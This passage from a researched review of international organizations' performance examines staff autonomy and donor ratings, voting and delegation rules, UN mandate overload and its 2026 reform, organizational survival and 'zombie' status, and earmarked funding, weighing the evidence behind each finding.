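| International Fund for Agricultural Development | Financing rural projects | 4.50 | 3.82 | 0.40 |
| WHO | Health rules, advice and technical help | 4.00 | 1.39 | −0.49 |
| UNAIDS | Coordinating work on HIV | 4.50 | 1.10 | −0.57 |
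| Gavi | Financing vaccination | 2.00 | 3.61 | 1.49 |
| Global Fund | Financing treatment and prevention | 2.00 | 3.16 | 0.83 |

WHO's early history shows how staff can lose autonomy without a change in the rules. Its founders wanted the Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's work, to consist of health experts serving in a personal capacity. In 1950 industrialized countries proposed turning the board into an ordinary intergovernmental body. The first Director-General, Brock Chisholm, stopped them by threatening to resign. Under his successor, board members increasingly gave in to pressure to act as national representatives anyway.

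The founders of Gavi and the Global Fund, by contrast, gave the staff few formal powers, but the staff have more freedom in practice. Countries apply for money with technical proposals that can run to hundreds of pages, and government delegates rely on the staff and on expert panels to judge them. Charities and companies also campaign for both organizations whenever they need new funds. Lall credits the staff's freedom with helping Gavi finance the vaccination of 764 million children by 2018.

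The share of funding from non-state sources again does not distinguish good performers from bad ones. Between 2001 and 2018, non-state donors provided 43% of contributions to Gavi, 29% to WHO, and only 12% to the highly rated Global Fund.

These cases also suggest that design matters. Both Gavi and the Global Fund are public–private partnerships, with charities and companies on their boards alongside governments. Gavi's board has enough non-governmental members to block a proposal when consensus fails. The founders chose to give them those seats. Neither autonomy index counts these seats, so the two organizations' low formal scores understate how far their founding rules limit the power of governments.

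### Which comes first, autonomy or success

Governments may leave an organization alone because it already works well. One donor government's representative on the Global Fund's board told Lall that its attitude to the staff was "If you keep delivering the goods, we'll keep our hands off." The timing of the data in Lall's 2017 study does not rule this out. The heads of the organizations answered his survey between September 2013 and January 2015, after the five governments had made their assessments, so good ratings could already have led governments to give some of the staff more freedom. Ratings may also affect budgets, and *The financial consequences of rating international institutions* (Lall, 2021) examines when and why they influence organizations' funding.

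In the article, Lall tried to deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, something that affects performance only by changing autonomy. He chose the technical complexity of the work. If complexity meets that condition and organizations with more complex work perform better, autonomy must be the reason. He measured complexity first by whether the staff do their own research and then by how many senior managers have a graduate qualification in the field. The link between autonomy and grades held with both measures.

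But the method works only if research and qualifications do not improve performance directly. That is hard to believe, since organizations presumably hire doctors to run health programmes because they expect them to do the job better. Lall acknowledges that this assumption cannot be verified from the data and advises caution about the results.

The book estimates both effects simultaneously and finds that autonomy improves grades and that good grades increase autonomy. Lall concludes that the first effect is stronger. It is more consistent, being statistically significant in six of seven models, compared with eight of 21 for the reverse effect. A rise of one standard deviation in autonomy improves the average grade by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The reverse effect averages about 1.1, although it varies a great deal between models. The book's figures therefore don't rule out that the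 reverse effect is just as large.

These estimates also depend on an assumption like the article's, that alliances and the type of work affect grades only through autonomy. The WFP's partners plainly help in other ways too, since they hand out much of its food. Lall repeated the analysis without alliances and found support for his argument, but that version still relied on the type of work.

A more direct test would check whether organizations improved after their staff gained more freedom. The statistics can't be used for this because very little changed within any one organization between 2008 and 2018, and the book's 293 observations are mostly repeated measurements of the same 54 organizations. The histories of the food and health agencies cover longer periods and trace the order of events, but they rely partly on interviews with officials, who have reasons to blame governments for failures.

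In his review of the book, Mansfield raises further questions more than he disputes the result. He asks why governments and others so often keep supporting organizations that perform badly, and how an ailing organization could recover. Both questions pose problems for the theory. If poor results lead governments to tighten their control, and tighter control makes results worse, it is hard to see how an organization like the FAO would ever recover.

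### What donors reward and whom they leave out

Donors might give high grades to organizations that suit them. Lall replies that a biased government would favour the organizations it controls, whose staff have little autonomy, so bias should hide the link he found between autonomy and high ratings. This is a fair answer to the charge of political favouritism, but aid ministries may also prefer work whose results can be counted. The World Bank, Gavi and the International Finance Corporation, all among the five highest-rated organizations in the book, distribute money and can report vaccinations, loans or clinics. UNESCO, the Commonwealth Secretariat and the UN's trade and development conference are among the bottom five, and much of their work is holding meetings, giving advice and publishing reports.

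The type of work an organization does could explain both its grades and its staff's autonomy. Organizations that help governments reach agreements tend to have less autonomous staff and to get low grades. Doing this work has a correlation of −0.65 with British grades, and autonomy has a correlation of 0.64, so the two are about equally useful for predicting an organization's British grade. Lall believes the type of work matters because it affects how closely governments can watch the staff. Alternatively, donors may find it easier to see the value of a vaccine than of a conference. Lall's main tests adjust for some other differences between organizations, including subject area in some versions, but not for the type of work.

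High grades may also leave out some harms. Mansfield points out that organizations that perform well can have harmful side effects that nobody anticipated, and says these deserve more study. A donor checking whether a programme met its targets might not notice them.

The data also do not settle whether a broad mandate is harmful. Lall finds no consistent link between grades and the number of subjects an organization deals with. But he counts only broad subjects, and most organizations have one or two. WHO, for example, has one, despite the enormous range of its work on health. His comparison therefore provides little evidence about organizations whose mandates are broad within a single field.

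The sample also limits the findings. Governments mostly assess bodies they fund, so large aid, health and food organizations dominate it. About a quarter of the organizations in the book monitor whether states keep their commitments. These monitors tend to have lower grades and less autonomous staff, though the difference in autonomy is no longer statistically clear once Lall adjusts for alliances and other differences.

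Most of these monitors rely on states' own reports, so the sample offers almost no information about inspectors who collect their own evidence. It includes neither the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical ones. A government has more reason to resist an autonomous inspector than an autonomous vaccine fund, because the inspector may accuse it of cheating. Staff autonomy might therefore matter even more for an inspectorate but be much harder to keep.

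## Counts of decisions: voting rules, delegated powers and breadth of mandate

Counts of decisions are less subjective than donor ratings, and they can be used to follow an organization for decades. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) counted the decisions of 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011 to find out whether the rules states write for an organization affect how much it can decide. Half of the organizations are global and half regional, and half work mainly in one field. The counts include only decisions by each organization's main governing body, such as the Council of the European Union or the UN Security Council.

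### Measuring growth in decisions

Raw counts are hard to compare across organizations, so Sommerer and colleagues compare each organization with its own past. Their short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years. A score of 1 on either index means no change. After the African Union replaced an older body in 2002, for example, its output rose for several years and then levelled off. The short-term index soon stopped showing an improvement, but the long-term index kept rising because its baseline included earlier decades of lower output.

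The indices rest on the assumption that an organization whose output grows is working more smoothly. This fits some well-known cases. The Security Council adopted more resolutions in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed fewer proposals, and the WTO's output fell as its members quarrelled.

But a body can pass many decisions that nobody follows. Suppose a fisheries commission sets ten catch limits every year and its members respect all of them, which gives it a score of 1. If the members start ignoring the limits and the commission responds with ten more resolutions, its score goes up. Sommerer and colleagues also recorded which decisions were binding, but governments can ignore binding decisions too.

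### Voting rules and delegated powers

Pooling means that member states decide by vote and no single state holds a veto. It is greatest under simple majority voting and lowest when decisions need unanimity or consensus. Of 266 organizations that Blake and Payton examined for 2004, 44% used majority voting, 18% used weighted voting, and 35% had no pooling.

Sommerer and colleagues found that more pooling goes with more decisions in the long run. They gave each organization a pooling score, and a quarter of the scores lie below 0.12 and a quarter above 0.37. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one has this predicted effect:

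change in long-term index = 0.561 × (0.37 − 0.12) = 0.14

The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. Between 2010 and 2011, the EU's long-term index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions. Majority voting may not account for all of this rise, because EU reforms in these decades also gave more power to the European Commission and the European Parliament.

The evidence for pooling is moderately good. The estimate adjusts for membership, staff numbers, other differences and each organization's constant characteristics, so it depends on organizations that changed their rules. But the level of pooling shows no clear effect on the short-term index. The long-term effect is not statistically significant if the calculation omits either the adjustment for constant characteristics or the one for events that affect all organizations in the same year, though there are sound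 reasons to include both.

Delegation, which gives powers to staff, courts or other independent bodies, reduced output, although Sommerer and colleagues had expected it to increase output too. Moving from a low delegation score (0.08) to a fairly high one (0.25) cuts the predicted short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. The exceptions were organizations that started with almost no delegation. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, for instance, took more decisions once it began to build up an administration.

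One explanation for the fall in output is that governments spend time supervising the bodies they have empowered. Another is that those bodies now take decisions that governments used to take, in which case the fall would not be a sign of trouble. To test the second explanation, Sommerer and colleagues examined each type of delegation separately. Delegating final decisions had no clear effect. The declines came from delegating agenda-setting and dispute settlement, so they conclude that the second explanation does not account for them. This conclusion is less convincing for dispute settlement, because governments with a court can leave an awkward question to the judges instead of passing a rule about it.

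The conflict between these results and Lall's finding about staff who have freedom in practice is smaller than it seems. Sommerer and colleagues measured formal powers, and they counted the decisions governments adopted rather than assessing the quality of the staff's work. A staff could run excellent programmes even if its governing body passes few resolutions.

### When one rule depends on another

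The effect of one design feature can depend on another. For example, in 1997 the Organization of American States (OAS) gave outside groups more access to its work. Such groups, which include charities, business associations and scientific bodies, can supply expertise and suggest compromises, but their help is wasted if a single government can block the result. In 2002 the OAS made more use of majority voting, which raised its pooling score from 0.29 to 0.41, and both of its output indices rose only after that change.

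The long-term estimates give the same picture for the whole sample:

effect of one more point of access = −0.319 + 1.135 × pooling

At the OAS's old pooling score of 0.29, more access has almost no effect on output (0.01). At its new score of 0.41, the effect is 0.15. In an organization with no pooling, more access would reduce output, presumably because more people have a say and any government can still refuse.

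The OAS case illustrates the idea but does not prove it, since much else changed in the Americas between 1997 and 2002. The effects of voting, delegation and access are also hard to separate statistically, because more than half of the reforms in the data changed all three at once and the data cover only 30 organizations.

Access also seems to reduce the drawbacks of delegation. Outside groups can back the staff's proposals and report on governments that break their promises. But in the long-term estimates, delegation increases output only where the access score is above about 0.8, and three quarters of the scores are below 0.74. The evidence for combining access with delegation is also weaker than the evidence for combining it with majority voting.

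A right to attend does not guarantee that groups turn up or are heard. In *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, Vikberg measured actual participation in 15 governing bodies of eight organizations between 1975 and 2017. He found no general link between participation and output, but participation was associated with more decisions when groups could take an active part and their numbers were modest. Groups may address delegates at the FAO's conference, for example, whereas the several hundred that attend the WTO's ministerial conferences can only watch. Admitting many observers who cannot speak may make an organization more open, but it probably won't help it make decisions.

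### Broad and narrow mandates

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks distinguish task-specific from general-purpose organizations. A task-specific organization, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, works in one field, while a general-purpose organization, such as the EU or the African Union, deals with the full range of problems facing a group of states. The distinction is about the variety of subjects, so a task-specific organization can still have a very heavy workload.

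Sommerer and colleagues counted the policy areas in each organization's mandate, which ranged from 1 to 25. They expected breadth to increase output, but in their main models it made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about whether broad organizations outperform narrow ones, because the models adjust for everything constant about an organization and the estimate therefore depends on mandates that grew or shrank during the period.

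The main argument for breadth, from Koremenos and colleagues, is still that members can trade concessions. Suppose two governments must both agree to any decision. The first would gain 5 from a fishing proposal and lose 2 from a shipping proposal, while the second would lose 2 from the fishing proposal and gain 5 from the shipping proposal. Each proposal would fail on its own, but the two together would leave each government better off by 3. A body that could deal only with fishing could not offer that package.

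Combining proposals can also prevent agreement. If, in the same example, other members insist on adding a tax proposal that makes the first government worse off by 4, the whole package leaves it worse off by 1, and it vetoes everything. WTO members opened the Doha Round of trade talks in 2001 to settle many subjects together, and Sommerer and colleagues cite its lack of progress as a sign of discord in the organization. Under majority voting, one losing government could not block the package, so a broad mandate is probably less of a burden for a body that decides this way.

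A broad mandate should also help an organization adapt, since it can take up a new problem without a new treaty. *Stability and change in international policy-making*, by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, examines this in practice, using software to sort 18,523 decisions from 1980 to 2015 into 16 topics. The decisions came from five general-purpose organizations: the African Union, the EU, the OAS, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation and the UN. More than half were UN General Assembly resolutions.

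Even these organizations concentrated on a few subjects. The five most common topics accounted for 66% of the EU's decisions and 83% of the UN's. A topic's share of the agenda usually changed little from one year to the next, but occasionally it tripled or collapsed. For example, the African Union suddenly gave labour much more attention after 2005, and security almost vanished from the OAS's agenda.

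Lundgren and colleagues measured this pattern with a statistic called L-kurtosis. It is 0.123 when changes follow a bell curve, and higher when there are more years with almost no change and more years with extreme change. The EU scored 0.23 and the UN 0.36. Laws and bills in Denmark, Belgium and the United States score between 0.25 and 0.29, so abrupt change is not unique to international organizations.

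Agendas changed most abruptly where agreement was hardest, in organizations that needed consensus among many dissimilar members. The correlation is 0.93, but it is fragile because it rests on only five organizations. Changes over time are better evidence. The UN's abruptness score fell from 0.46 to 0.22 after the Cold War ended and its members' interests moved closer together. The score of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation rose from 0.21 to 0.41 as it took in new members and rivalries grew. The OAS fits less well, because its agenda became more abrupt even as its members became more democratic and so, by the study's measure, more alike. Lundgren and colleagues attribute this to new disputes over trade and relations with the United States, which is plausible, but they reached that explanation after seeing the result.

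General-purpose organizations can therefore take up new problems, but often late and in a rush. The study did not include any narrow organizations, so it is unclear whether they adapt any worse.

A narrow mandate also makes success easier to judge. Gavi can count vaccinated children, but no comparable figure exists for the UN General Assembly, whose agenda in 2024 included 371 recurring items and sub-items.

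### Mandates that outgrow their resources

The fullest evidence on overloaded mandates comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), which Secretary-General António Guterres's staff published as part of his UN80 reform programme. The UN usually uses "mandate" to mean a single instruction from member states, so the review measures how tasks accumulate as well as how many subjects the organization covers. Since 1946 the main UN bodies have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements containing such instructions. UN offices still cite nearly 4,000 of these documents to justify their budgets.

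| What the review counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active mandate documents with no instructions for review or termination | More than 85% |
| General Assembly resolutions in 2024 ordering new work "within existing resources" | More than 15%, over four times the rate in 2000 |
| Average length of resolutions in 2024 | More than 3,000 words, nearly triple the length thirty years earlier |
| Meetings in 2024 | 27,000 |
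| Secretariat reports in 2024 | More than 1,100, nearly 65% of them with fewer than 2,000 downloads |
| Direct cost of meetings and reports in 2024 | More than $360 million, over 10% of the regular budget |

New work without new money has to displace existing work, and managers have limited freedom to choose what to drop. Nearly half of the active documents name the office that must carry out a task, and donors earmarked over 85% of the UN system's voluntary funding in 2023. Guterres told the General Assembly that the UN risked becoming "more focused on process than on results", according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

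The review also shows that counting decisions can be misleading. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been over 80% identical to the previous version, yet a simple tally would count each of them as a new achievement. Small changes in wording can still matter, and repeating a principle may help to establish it.

The figures are good evidence that the UN is overloaded, but they do not measure the harm this causes. The review did not judge the merits of any mandate or test whether offices with fewer tasks get better results. The secretariat whose staff wrote it would also benefit from more money and fewer detailed instructions. And the problem may be less the breadth of the UN's work than the failure to end old tasks, which could affect a narrow organization too. About 50 of the budget citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such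 as the Millennium Development Goals, whose deadline passed in 2015.

In 2006, governments began a review to clear out old mandates, but taking them one at a time proved unmanageable, and the problems the review identified have since grown worse. Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) reports that the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 on 31 March 2026 to try again. The UN General Assembly's *Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review for an Efficient and Effective United Nations* (2026) requires a government proposing a new mandate to set out its expected impact and likely cost. Every new or renewed mandate must include a review clause, and reviews must look at outcomes and impact as well as activities and outputs.

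The resolution lets governments continue much as before. The UN can still fund new work from existing resources "where appropriate". An old mandate without an expiry date stays in force until it is fully implemented or member states decide otherwise. The review of old mandates exempts those that created institutions, set universal norms or relate to current threats to peace, unless member states agree to include them. Guterres has until the end of December 2026 to identify mandates that are inactive, duplicated or complete. A working group of member states will consider his findings by the end of March 2027, according to *UNGA strengthens mandate creation, implementation and review*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Ending any of those mandates will then require another decision by the governments that created them.

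## Records of survival: which organizations stay active, stall or close

Researchers often count an international organization as active from the day its members sign the treaty, even if it does nothing afterwards. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade body for North Africa, went 18 years without a full meeting, but a widely used dataset lists it as an existing organization throughout. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) instead measures vitality, meaning whether an organization still meets and still produces what it was created to produce.

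### Alive, dead or zombie

Gray's study covers 70 economic organizations from 1948 to 2013, counting renamed versions separately. All aimed at free trade among their members, so she could judge them by the same result. She compared the members' actual trade with the trade predicted by a gravity model, a standard tool in economics. The model estimates how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past, without taking trade agreements into account.

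An organization counts as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omits it or lists it as inactive. It is a zombie if it is active but its members trade less than predicted, and alive if it meets at least once and its members trade at least as much as predicted.

Suppose three countries belong to such an organization. The model predicts trade of $500 million between the first and second, $300 million between the first and third, and $200 million between the second and third. The actual figures are $450 million, $310 million and $140 million.

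actual trade − predicted trade = 900 − 1,000 = −$100 million

The organization held two meetings that year, so it was a zombie. The table adds two later years.

| Year | Yearbook record | Predicted trade ($ million) | Actual trade ($ million) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two meetings | 1,000 | 900 | −100 | Zombie |
| 2 | One meeting | 1,050 | 1,080 | +30 | Alive |
| 3 | Inactive | 1,100 | 1,150 | +50 | Dead |

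Across all the years, about 52% of Gray's organizations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The living included the EU and Mercosur, and the zombies included Black Sea Economic Cooperation. Many organizations moved between categories. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (Reinsberg, 2024) used Gray's data on 43 regional organizations and found that 35 had been zombies in at least one year.

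The trade test is rough because a gravity model's predictions are averages over many pairs of countries, so some groups will always trade less than predicted, however good their organizations are. It also doesn't measure success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Still, Gray's scores agree well with three other measures of how regional economic organizations perform, and her main results held when she adjusted for signs of other productive work.

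### Staff and the headquarters city

Gray attributes these differences to whether an organization has good staff who are free to act. Organizations in the same region compete for the same officials, and few people who have other options will move to a dangerous city to work for a secretariat with no influence.

She measured autonomy in practice on a scale from 0, for no independent institutions, to 5, for institutions that make the main decisions. She measured the appeal of each headquarters city by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees there, compared with other headquarters cities in the region. The organizations don't pay this money, but it indicates how unattractive a posting is. The Southern African Development Community has its headquarters in Gaborone, Botswana, where the rate is zero. A rival with many of the same members has its secretariat in Lusaka,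 Zambia, where the rate rose from 10% in 1997 to 20% in 2007.

Both factors predicted vitality after Gray adjusted for members' wealth, conflicts and similarity, among other things. Her estimates can be converted into odds:

effect of one more point of city hardship = e^1.671 = 5.3

effect of one more point of autonomy = e^−2.923 = 0.05

If an organization were equally likely to be alive or a zombie, a one-point rise in its hardship score would make it about five times as likely to be a zombie as alive, while a one-point rise in autonomy would make it about 19 times as likely to be alive as a zombie. Effects this large are hard to take literally. The estimates have wide margins of error and come from 562 yearly observations, many of them of the same organizations.

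The two factors also seem to affect different outcomes. When Gray tested each outcome separately, greater autonomy made an organization more likely to be alive and less likely to be dead, but had no clear link with being a zombie. Hardship made an organization more likely to be a zombie, but had no clear link with death. Gray lists the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as alive even though its independent institutions are only nominal and its secretariat is in Jakarta, where the hardship rate is 25%.

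The location of an organization's secretariat can become a problem, as it did for the Caribbean trade organization CARICOM. Its members chose Georgetown to acknowledge the role of Guyana's leader, Forbes Burnham, in creating the organization. Guyana had been fairly prosperous for the region, with an income per person in 1960 of $299, compared with $379 in Barbados and $429 in Jamaica. It later became the second-poorest country in the Western Hemisphere, and Georgetown had high rates of robbery and violent crime. By 2007 the hardship rate there was 25%.

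A review that CARICOM commissioned in 2012 found the organization in crisis. The secretariat had once attracted the "cream of the crop" but now struggled to fill senior posts. Young professionals stayed just long enough to improve their CVs. A committed group of older officials, many past retirement age, held the top posts, and few people were ready to replace them. The review predates Guyana's oil boom, so the secretariat's location in Georgetown may be less of a handicap in recruiting now.

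### Closures since 1815

Gray's sample covers one kind of organization. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organizations of all kinds founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist.

| How the organization ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | Eurasian Economic Community, 2015 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
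| It faded away through inactivity | 48 | Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with another organization or joined one | 40 | Two European space bodies, 1975 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

The organizations that closed had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had closed within two decades. The risk of closure was highest in the first 30 years. Closures also rose with political upheaval. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations closed, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

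The First World War is a useful test because it affected every international organization at once. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 closed during the war or in the decade after it. Both security organizations closed, but only two of the 19 technical ones did. The survivors included the organizations that set common rules for post and telegraphs. Surviving organizations had 14 members on average, twice as many as those that closed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies last because their work is useful and rarely causes political conflict.

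Nine of the 12 European organizations closed. Two of the three survivors were the commissions for the Rhine and the Danube, which were unusually independent. The Danube commission collected dues from ships, could borrow money, and issued binding rules without its members' approval. This is some evidence that independent income and powers help an organization survive a crisis. But European governments also cared a great deal about these rivers, and the victors changed both commissions' membership to suit themselves.

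Over the whole period, 28% of global organizations closed, compared with 41% of regional ones. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, European organizations have seven times the risk of closing that global ones have. But the model also includes a separate, large reduction in risk for organizations that restrict membership by geography, as regional ones usually do, so the raw shares are a safer guide to how global and regional organizations compare.

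The evidence on breadth of mandate is similarly mixed. In the model, general-purpose organizations have less than half the closure risk of economic ones, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that breadth helps an organization adapt. But on the model's separate measure of the range of issues covered, organizations of medium scope have less than half the risk of broad ones. Both estimates are uncertain, and the two effects would largely cancel out for an organization that is both general-purpose and broad.

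Size is a better predictor of survival. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) classes an organization as major if it has at least 50 staff, strong powers such as binding arbitration, or at least half the world's states as members. In the Correlates of War data, 10% of 153 major organizations had died, compared with 33% of 381 minor ones. Among organizations with at least 50 staff, 5% had died, and among those with at least 300, one of 49 had (2%).

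In an earlier article, from 2021, the same two researchers also found that organizations with more than 50 staff were more likely to survive. One reason is that a large staff can look for new work when the old work runs out, and can resist attempts to close the organization. Members also have reasons to keep it, since a replacement would take considerable effort to negotiate and they may be able to use its assets for something else. After the Cold War, for example, NATO's officials and the United States worked together to extend the alliance's mandate to crises outside its members' territory.

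However, a large staff does not guarantee survival. The International Refugee Organization employed nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but its members closed it in 1952 because they no longer saw a need for it. By contrast, governments still wanted an organization to keep the peace when they closed the League of Nations, but they thought the League had done so badly that it was worth building another.

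### Why researchers disagree about closures

In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray (2026) writes that organizations "very rarely die outright". This seems to contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that more than a third have ended.

Part of the difference is the period over which closures accumulate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, counted deaths among 532 organizations. Deaths occurred in only 0.7% of the yearly observations, yet about a quarter of the organizations had died by 2014. If 0.7% of organizations close each year, the share that closes within 50 years is:

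1 − 0.993^50 = 0.30

Closure is therefore rare in any one year but common over a long period.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the death of an organization. Of the 218 organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts as dead, 101 merged with another, joined one or were replaced by a successor. If those 101 are not counted as deaths, the share that died falls from 39% to 21%.

When members dissolve an organization, other institutions may continue its work. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, followed the functions and assets of 26 major organizations that had ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them, took over parts of another 12, and took over nothing from the remaining five. The UN refugee agency, for instance, moved into the International Refugee Organization's field and soon took on similar operational tasks. Dijkstra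 and colleagues also found that two leading datasets disagree about what happened to a fifth of the organizations that ended, partly because the datasets rely on formal legal succession. Governments may avoid a formal link between old and new bodies because it raises awkward questions about debts and membership.

Whether the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) died depends on the definition of death. The United States created it in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The aid ended, and talks on a European free-trade area failed, but members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Dijkstra and Debre count the OEEC among 21 major organizations that died, while Gray treats it as having changed.

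Her 2026 scheme has four states, based on how an organization's meetings and activities compare with its own recent past.

| State | Meetings | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Stable or rising | Stable or rising |
| Stagnation | Continue | Fall, or stay at a low level |
| Change | Stable or falling | Rise, especially in new forms |
| Decline or death | Fall | Fall |

The OEEC was active, then stagnated, and then changed. The World Bank did much the same. In the 1950s, having lost its original task of rebuilding Europe, it mostly made loans for infrastructure and energy. In the 1960s, under its president George Woods, it took up development policy and research, and by the early 1970s it was expanding broadly.

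Gray warns that none of these states shows whether an organization performs well, because a busy organization can achieve very little. The new scheme is less demanding in this respect than her 2018 test. That test would have classed a trade body as a zombie if it held its usual meetings and published its usual reports but its members traded less than predicted. The new scheme would class the same body as alive.

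She also argues that a dormant organization can be useful because it may preserve legal authority, experience and a place to meet, at low cost, until governments want to cooperate again. The OEEC is a good example, but this is easy to see in hindsight. In 1958 a member could reasonably have regarded its meetings as a waste of money, and the scheme would not have shown whether that member was right.

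### Rival organizations and departing members

New organizations often overlap with old ones. Reinsberg found that those with more overlap were more likely to survive, even though competition for money and staff might be expected to force the weaker ones to close. He measured how similar each organization's tasks and subjects were to those of existing organizations when it was founded. The predicted chance of survival rose from 57.5% for organizations with the least overlap to 89.7% for those with the most.

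The link held only when the overlapping organizations shared members, and only among organizations with many powerful member states. Reinsberg's explanation is that powerful states keep several organizations going in a field so that they can take each issue to the one most likely to favour them.

Overlap did not have this benefit for organizations with fewer powerful members. Among the regional economic bodies in Gray's data, overlap was associated with a higher risk of becoming a zombie. Weaker governments may keep a duplicate organization open without being able to use it much. However, Reinsberg's test covered only 43 organizations, and Gray found no clear link between vitality and the number of competing organizations in a region.

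Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organization was no more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal, and that the number of states leaving made no clear difference. In about 40% of withdrawals, the state later returned.

The exit of a founding member was different. It multiplied the risk of death by about five:

e^1.664 = 5.3

This estimate depends on very few cases, since only 7% of the organizations that died, or about ten, had lost any member beforehand. Some of these exits were also signs of existing trouble. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when new technology was reducing demand for tin. The Council could not hold up the price and closed in 1990. Australia's departure from the International Bauxite Association looks more like a cause of closure. Australia produced 30% of the world's bauxite, and without it the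 association had little control over the market.

Surprisingly, organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimate of −37 implies almost no risk, but statistical models tend to produce such extreme figures when a group contains no deaths. It probably means only that no organization died in the year after such an exit. The longer record is more informative. Of 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and five eventually died. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six.

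Some organizations reformed after a powerful member left. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget after the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave. It cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised more money, but the United States did not come back.

The American exit from WHO is too recent to appear in these data. So far, WHO has responded similarly, by cutting its planned budget. The historical record suggests that the organization will survive, but not that it will do its work as well with less money.

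### Causes and symptoms of being ignored

Organizations that governments ignore tend to have unattractive headquarters, staff with little freedom, few employees and few members. Some of these traits may cause the neglect, while others may result from it.

The headquarters city provides the strongest evidence of a causal effect, because governments usually choose it long before an organization stalls. CARICOM's founders, for example, did not expect the organization to fail when they chose Georgetown. But a host country's decline can reduce its trade as well as drive away officials, and Gray measured vitality partly by trade. She also had no direct measure of staff quality. The review of CARICOM supports her explanation but covers only one secretariat.

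Low autonomy could be either a cause or a symptom of an organization's decline. Staff who cannot propose or amend anything will struggle to revive an organization, but governments that have lost interest in it have little reason to give staff more power. The link between autonomy and donor ratings could also run in either direction.

Small size may partly result from an organization's decline. Dijkstra and Debre used staff numbers from the last year in which an organization reported them, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the last recorded number of members. A failing organization may have lost both staff and members by then. Dijkstra and Debre note that organizations that start with fewer than 50 staff rarely grow past that number, but this doesn't rule out that some dying organizations were once larger.

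A large number of similar organizations may also be a sign that cooperation is difficult. Governments in Central Asia repeatedly renamed or replaced their economic organization over about twenty years but made little progress on trade. Each new body added to the count of rivals, but these governments had found it hard to cooperate from the start.

In her 2026 brief, Gray distinguishes organizations whose members do not want them to act from those whose members want action but whose staff lack the means. When an organization keeps meeting without results, it is often a sign that its members do not want it to act, and neither extra money nor a new structure can solve that problem. CARICOM could have offered senior staff better pay or moved its office, but neither step would have saved the International Tin Council, because some of its most important members had left and the rest could no longer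 control the price of tin.

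## Project and budget records: who pays and who decides on the ground

Even governments that want an organization to act can pay for it in ways that make its work harder. They can let the staff decide how to spend the money, or attach instructions about where it must go and what the staff must report. Lall's ratings cannot be used to separate the effect of this choice, because his index combines funding with other parts of staff autonomy. Development banks and aid agencies have better evidence because they run thousands of projects under different conditions and grade many of them afterwards.

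### Control by budget line

*How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham 2024) reports that donors earmarked 61% of the UN's $60 billion budget in 2021. The share was nearly 80% for the UN programmes and agencies that deliver aid and run projects. The governing bodies have no direct control over earmarked money.

Graham traces earmarking to the 1960s. The UN's early technical assistance programmes ran on voluntary contributions, but their rules did not let donors choose how staff used the money. This ban may have been unusual, because the UN's general financial regulations had allowed donors to name a purpose since 1950. The Netherlands and Sweden then offered contributions for particular purposes, and the UN Development Programme lifted the ban in 1967. The two governments wanted to help the UN do more and did not intend to weaken its governing bodies. Decades later,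 other donors used the new rules to replace unearmarked contributions with earmarked ones and limit what the UN did.

Earmarks give wealthy governments control they could not win in a vote. Suppose an agency has 100 members with one vote each, and ten of them provide $90 million of its $100 million budget. The other 90 members vote to spend everything on rural clinics. Without earmarks, the clinics get the full $100 million, but if the ten donors have earmarked their contributions for disease surveillance at borders, the clinics get only the remaining $10 million.

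Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, found this kind of substitution among funds that pay for climate projects. Funds associated with development banks give bigger contributors more votes. In the UN system, where members expect equal votes, wealthy states instead sought rules that let donors earmark their contributions. Voting shares can therefore be a poor guide to who runs an organization that depends on voluntary money.

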